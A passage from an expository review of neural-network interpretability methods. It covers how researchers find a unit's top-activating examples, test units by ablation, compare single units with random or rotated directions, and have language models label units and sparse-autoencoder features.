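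Class labels are also a poor substitute for the names that people gave, because they can make a unit look worse than a well-chosen name would. A unit that responded perfectly to dogs' faces would have low precision by Gale and colleagues' measure, because ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds. A unit that detected an orange-and-black wing pattern reliably would still have low recall for monarchs if many of the photographs showed closed wings or distant butterflies.

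The butterfly unit also comes from a fully connected layer of a network trained on objects, whereas Zhou and colleagues made their strongest claims about pool5 in a network trained on scenes. Gale and colleagues did examine bus units from two scene networks with newer architectures. Network Dissection, a later automatic method of naming units, had identified these units, and the ones it scored highest in each network had 27 and 53 buses among their top 100 images. Both would have failed the 75% cut-off, so they are evidence against the automatic names more than against the crowd's.

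The difference between precision and recall also appears in language models. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied a language model's features, which are learned combinations of its units. They had another model write new texts resembling each feature's top examples, and checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that scored as highly interpretable on an automatic test, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts. That is only 6%, but the researchers had already excluded rare features and those that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples.

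### Removing units

Researchers can also test whether a unit matters by removing it, which is called ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that class selectivity, or how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the rest, poorly predicted how much removing the unit hurt a network. If so, the units with the clearest top examples might not be the ones worth studying.

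Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the effect is hard to see in overall accuracy. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero. Removing a unit whose top images showed beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

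Among 365 classes, the worst-hit one will show some loss by chance. The team therefore also removed random combinations of units, each a single direction in the layer's activations. The largest losses were smaller than those from removing individual units, so picking the worst class does not fully explain why the damage was concentrated in a few classes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found the same pattern in another scene network. When 4 of a layer's 512 units were removed, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing 20 cut it to 53.5%, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

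These experiments are good evidence that the network uses such units, and that a unit's top examples give a fair idea of what it is used for. They don't show that the names are exact. A unit that responded to pillows or headboards would also help the network recognize bedrooms, and removing it would do similar damage. Gale and colleagues likewise consider the 2018 results consistent with units that respond to features only weakly correlated with an object.

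The results may not extend to fully connected layers like the butterfly unit's. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found that removing a selective unit from such a layer slightly improved performance, whereas removing unselective ones reduced it significantly. Networks with both kinds of unit still performed better, so the selective units had some use.

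Ablation also tests only what a trained network relies on. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this objection and describes an experiment in which researchers instead penalized class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it can make them perform worse. A network may therefore depend on its bed unit even though another network, trained differently, could recognize bedrooms without one.

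## How top examples became routine, and the challenge to reading single units

Naming or removing a unit makes sense only if single units are worth studying. Some researchers doubted this as early as 2013, when searching for top examples was just becoming common in work on convolutional networks.

A group at Berkeley used the search that year in its plainest form, without a deconvnet or a covering test. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, presented a system for finding objects in photographs. It picks out about 2,000 regions of each photograph that might contain an object and runs each region through a convolutional network. To see what the network had learned, they treated one unit as if it were an object detector by itself:

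1. Compute the unit's activation on about 10 million regions held out from training.
2. Sort the regions from highest to lowest activation.
3. Remove regions that overlap too much with a higher-ranked one.
4. Display the regions left at the top.

Removing overlaps keeps a single photograph from filling the display with near-copies of the same region. Girshick and colleagues showed the top 16 regions for each pool5 unit they displayed, without averaging them, because they wanted to see the different kinds of input that activate a unit. One unit responded to both dogs' faces and arrays of dots, which an average would have blurred together. A dog's eyes and nose are also dark spots, so the unit may respond to a single pattern with no everyday name, but the display can't confirm this.

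The visualization also does little to show which part of a region caused a response. The system stretches every region to 227×227 pixels, and a pool5 unit has a receptive field of 195×195, about three quarters of that area. The team chose six of the 256 units as a representative sample for the main figure.

It is hard to say who first displayed such regions. Zeiler and Fergus released their paper in the same month, November 2013, and in that version they credit Donahue and colleagues with identifying the patches responsible for strong activations in higher layers. They probably meant *DeCAF* (2013), which is mainly about reusing a network's activations as features for other tasks. Donahue also worked on the Berkeley paper. Erhan and colleagues had already described the basic search in 2009.

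### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, already treated the search for top examples as a shared method, citing Girshick and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus, Erhan and colleagues, and a 2009 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. Erhan, Goodfellow and Fergus also co-wrote the 2013 paper, so the challenge to reading single units came partly from people whose own work it called into question.

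Write φ(x) for the list of activations that a layer produces for the image x, and I for a set of held-out images. Let eᵢ be a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and v a list of random numbers. Szegedy and colleagues compared two searches:

- single unit: x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all x in I
- random direction: x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over all x in I

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. With eᵢ, only unit i's activation remains, so the first formula is the ordinary search for a top example. The second ranks images by a random mixture of all units in the layer.

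Suppose a layer has two units, and three photographs produce the activations (5, 0) for a dog, (0, 5) for a lawn and (4, 4) for a dog on a lawn. The dog activates the first unit most, and the lawn activates the second most. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the three photographs score 3, 4 and 5.6, so the dog on the lawn comes first. In a larger collection, the top photographs for this direction might all show dogs on lawns, a clear theme that neither unit has on its own.

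Szegedy and colleagues ran both searches on a network for MNIST digits and on AlexNet. The top digits for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for AlexNet also seemed to share a theme, whether the search used a unit or a random direction. The team concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. If that is right, a coherent set of top examples is not evidence that a unit is special, since almost any direction would produce one.

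However, they made the comparison by eye. They wrote the theme descriptions themselves, showed only a few units and directions, and did not count how many had no theme. Shared themes are also easy to find in digits. Several of the rows consist almost entirely of 2s, and ten pictures of a 2 will share a stroke however the images are ranked.

In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues also found that changes too small to see could make a network misclassify a photograph, a discovery that became better known than their finding about random directions. They warned that inspecting top images shows how a network behaves on only one part of its possible inputs.

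### Rotating the units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgment by eye with a measurement. Several of them had worked on the crowd-labelling study of scene networks. In place of paid workers they used Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels. They scored each unit in four steps:

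1. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the regions above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the total area where the marked regions and the labelled regions overlap by the total area that either covers. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Count the unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

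This cut-off is low. If a unit's marked regions and the labelled lamps each covered 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels would be enough, since 77 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 77) is just over 0.04. The cut-off has to be low partly because each unit counts as active at so few positions. If a concept covered 5% of all pixels, even a unit whose marked regions all lay inside it would have an IoU of only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

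They then rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, replacing them with 256 new directions at right angles to each other. With two units and a turn of 45 degrees, the activations (a, b) become ((a + b)/√2, (b − a)/√2). The next layer can undo the rotation and recover a and b, so the network classifies images exactly as well as before. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If single units were no better than random directions, the rotated layer should have matched about as many concepts as the original.

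Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other networks in a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a scene network on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% and 51.9% respectively, so the network could use either version almost equally well.

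One of their examples helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference. For several concepts, Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the best single unit with the best direction in a rotated layer. For heads, the rotated direction's top patches looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than the unit's. A random direction can therefore have convincing top examples and still match the concept less well than a unit, much as the butterfly unit looked better in its top 60 than in the full ranking. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, also reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units.

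The rotation test is good evidence that units in these networks match nameable concepts far more often than they would by chance. But the result depends heavily on the list of concepts. Broden has labels for dogs and for grass, but a direction that responded only to dogs on lawns would match neither label well and might not count as a detector. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from the list. Each concept corresponds to an English word, so the test can't distinguish a meaningless direction from one whose meaning takes a phrase to describe. When raters judged labels for the fifth layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic ones and 91% of the ones people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

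The alignment also depends on training. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that a network trained with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations in each layer, was slightly more accurate but had far fewer detectors. They suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its units during training.

Even if single units are easier to interpret than random directions, they are not necessarily the best choice. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and suggests that units may not be the right elements to interpret. Researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues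 (2026) compared 100 units of the vision model DINOv3 with 100 features from a variant of this method. They generated four images for each unit and feature, and the language model GPT-5.4 rated how clearly the four shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Features averaged 2.90 and units 2.24. Because the images were synthetic and the rater was a machine, this is only indirect evidence about real top examples, but it suggests that learned directions can be easier to interpret than units.

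### From research papers to common practice

The search spread despite the challenge. The tool that Yosinski and colleagues released in 2015 was free, came with a trained network and also displayed every unit's response to a live webcam picture. They intended it partly for the many newcomers to the field, who might have little idea why their networks worked. They also divided earlier methods for studying single units into "dataset-centric" ones, which need a collection of images, and "network-centric" ones, which need only the network. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) used the same division to organize the subject. Georgia Tech's lecture slides on the MIT scene study show that the method was also taught in class.

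*Feature Visualization* made the most influential case for synthetic images, arguing that they separate what causes a response from what only accompanies it. Synthesis is also more flexible, because a researcher can see how an image would have to change for a second unit to respond as well, which may not be possible with a fixed collection of images.

The article also explains that a collection of real images shows more of the variety in what a unit responds to than synthesis does, and that it includes images that activate the unit to different degrees. For one unit, the synthetic image showed eyes and downward curves, suggesting that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. A set of images optimized to differ from each other suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Real images broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

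These papers suggest some reasons why top examples caught on. Girshick and colleagues recommended the search as simple and direct. It needs no gradients, and it needs none of the constraints that keep synthetic images from turning into noise, because photographs already look natural.

Speed is less clearly an advantage of dataset examples. Zhou, Luo and colleagues needed 4,252 seconds to search ImageNet's photographs, but only 48 seconds to make an image by activation maximization. However, one pass through a collection gives every unit's activations, so searching for a thousand units need not take a thousand times as long.

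### Labels written by language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its units has an activation at every token. A top example is then a passage in which some token activates the unit very strongly. According to Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, most automatic labelling follows a method that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023:

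1. Run a large collection of text through GPT-2, a small early language model, and record each unit's activations.
2. Give the passages with the highest activations to GPT-4, a much more capable model, along with the activation at each token.
3. Have GPT-4 write a short description of what the unit responds to.
4. Have GPT-4 predict the unit's activations on text from the description alone, and compare its predictions with the real ones.

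GPT-4 names the units, as paid workers did in the MIT study, and the last step adds a test that the study did not apply to the workers' names. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up the contents of language models, offers descriptions based on the same method.

Two of the objections from 2009 apply here too. The first concerns how many examples to keep. Golimblevskaia and colleagues cite earlier work finding that using more than five or ten passages improves the descriptions little. The second concerns which part of the input matters, since the activations show where in the passage a unit responded, but an earlier word may have caused the response. One feature responded to words such as "and", "in" and "the" in passages about anatomy, so a model writing its label would have to guess the topic from the surrounding text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tried tracing which earlier tokens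 contributed to a response and hiding the rest. For another feature, the remaining tokens, such as "this" and "former", showed that it responded to things the text had already mentioned.

Many labelling systems now describe learned features instead of single units. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used one such system, MaxAct*, for comparison. It searches 2.3 billion tokens for each feature's 1,000 highest activations, draws 15 of them at random, and sends the corresponding passages to a language model. These examples are therefore more varied than the top 15 would be, but all still come from the extreme upper end of the feature's activation range.

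### Strong activations or the whole range

Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that labeling a feature from its top examples is too narrow, because if the feature has one dominant meaning and a weaker one, the label almost always describes only the dominant one. They instead divided each feature's activations into 20 bands and drew 100 examples across them, giving extra weight to bands with few examples. They then grouped the examples by which parts of the model had caused the activation, and a language model described each group and combined the descriptions.

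Their results only partly support sampling the whole range. Descriptions made this way from 24 million tokens were competitive with those from MaxAct*. But the best descriptions came from combining their tracing method with the top activations from the collection of 2.3 billion tokens. The two versions differ in both collection size and sampling, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weaker activations helped.

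Zhou, Luo and colleagues illustrated what top examples could miss by generating images that activated one DINOv3 feature to different degrees. At lower activations, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball became prominent and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest images would probably conclude that the feature responds to tennis balls and miss its response to courts.

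This is a single feature, and its images came from a generator trained on ImageNet, so some of the shift could reflect which pictures the generator produces easily. Sorting real photographs by activation would test the shift more directly. People who did not know which method had made each image also rated the team's images higher than those from two other ways of generating images. The study did not include real top examples, which had helped people more than synthetic images in Borowski and colleagues' first experiments.

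Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They began with a labelled concept, such as "car", and found a corresponding direction in the network's activations. Most activations along such directions were unreliable signs of the concept. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored higher than 98% of the tokens from images without it. But most images containing the concept had at least one token above that level.

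Goldberg and colleagues therefore tried detecting concepts from the strongest activations alone. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when both precision and recall are high. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, their method scored 0.83, while asking the model directly whether the concept was present scored 0.69. Detection got worse when they included activations below the top 5 to 10% for the concept.

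The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Goldberg and colleagues wanted to know whether an image contains a concept they had already chosen, and a very strong activation is good evidence that it does. Someone labelling an unknown feature needs to know everything that activates it, including tennis courts without a ball. The top 5% of a concept's activations is also usually a much larger sample than the nine or sixteen images in a typical display.
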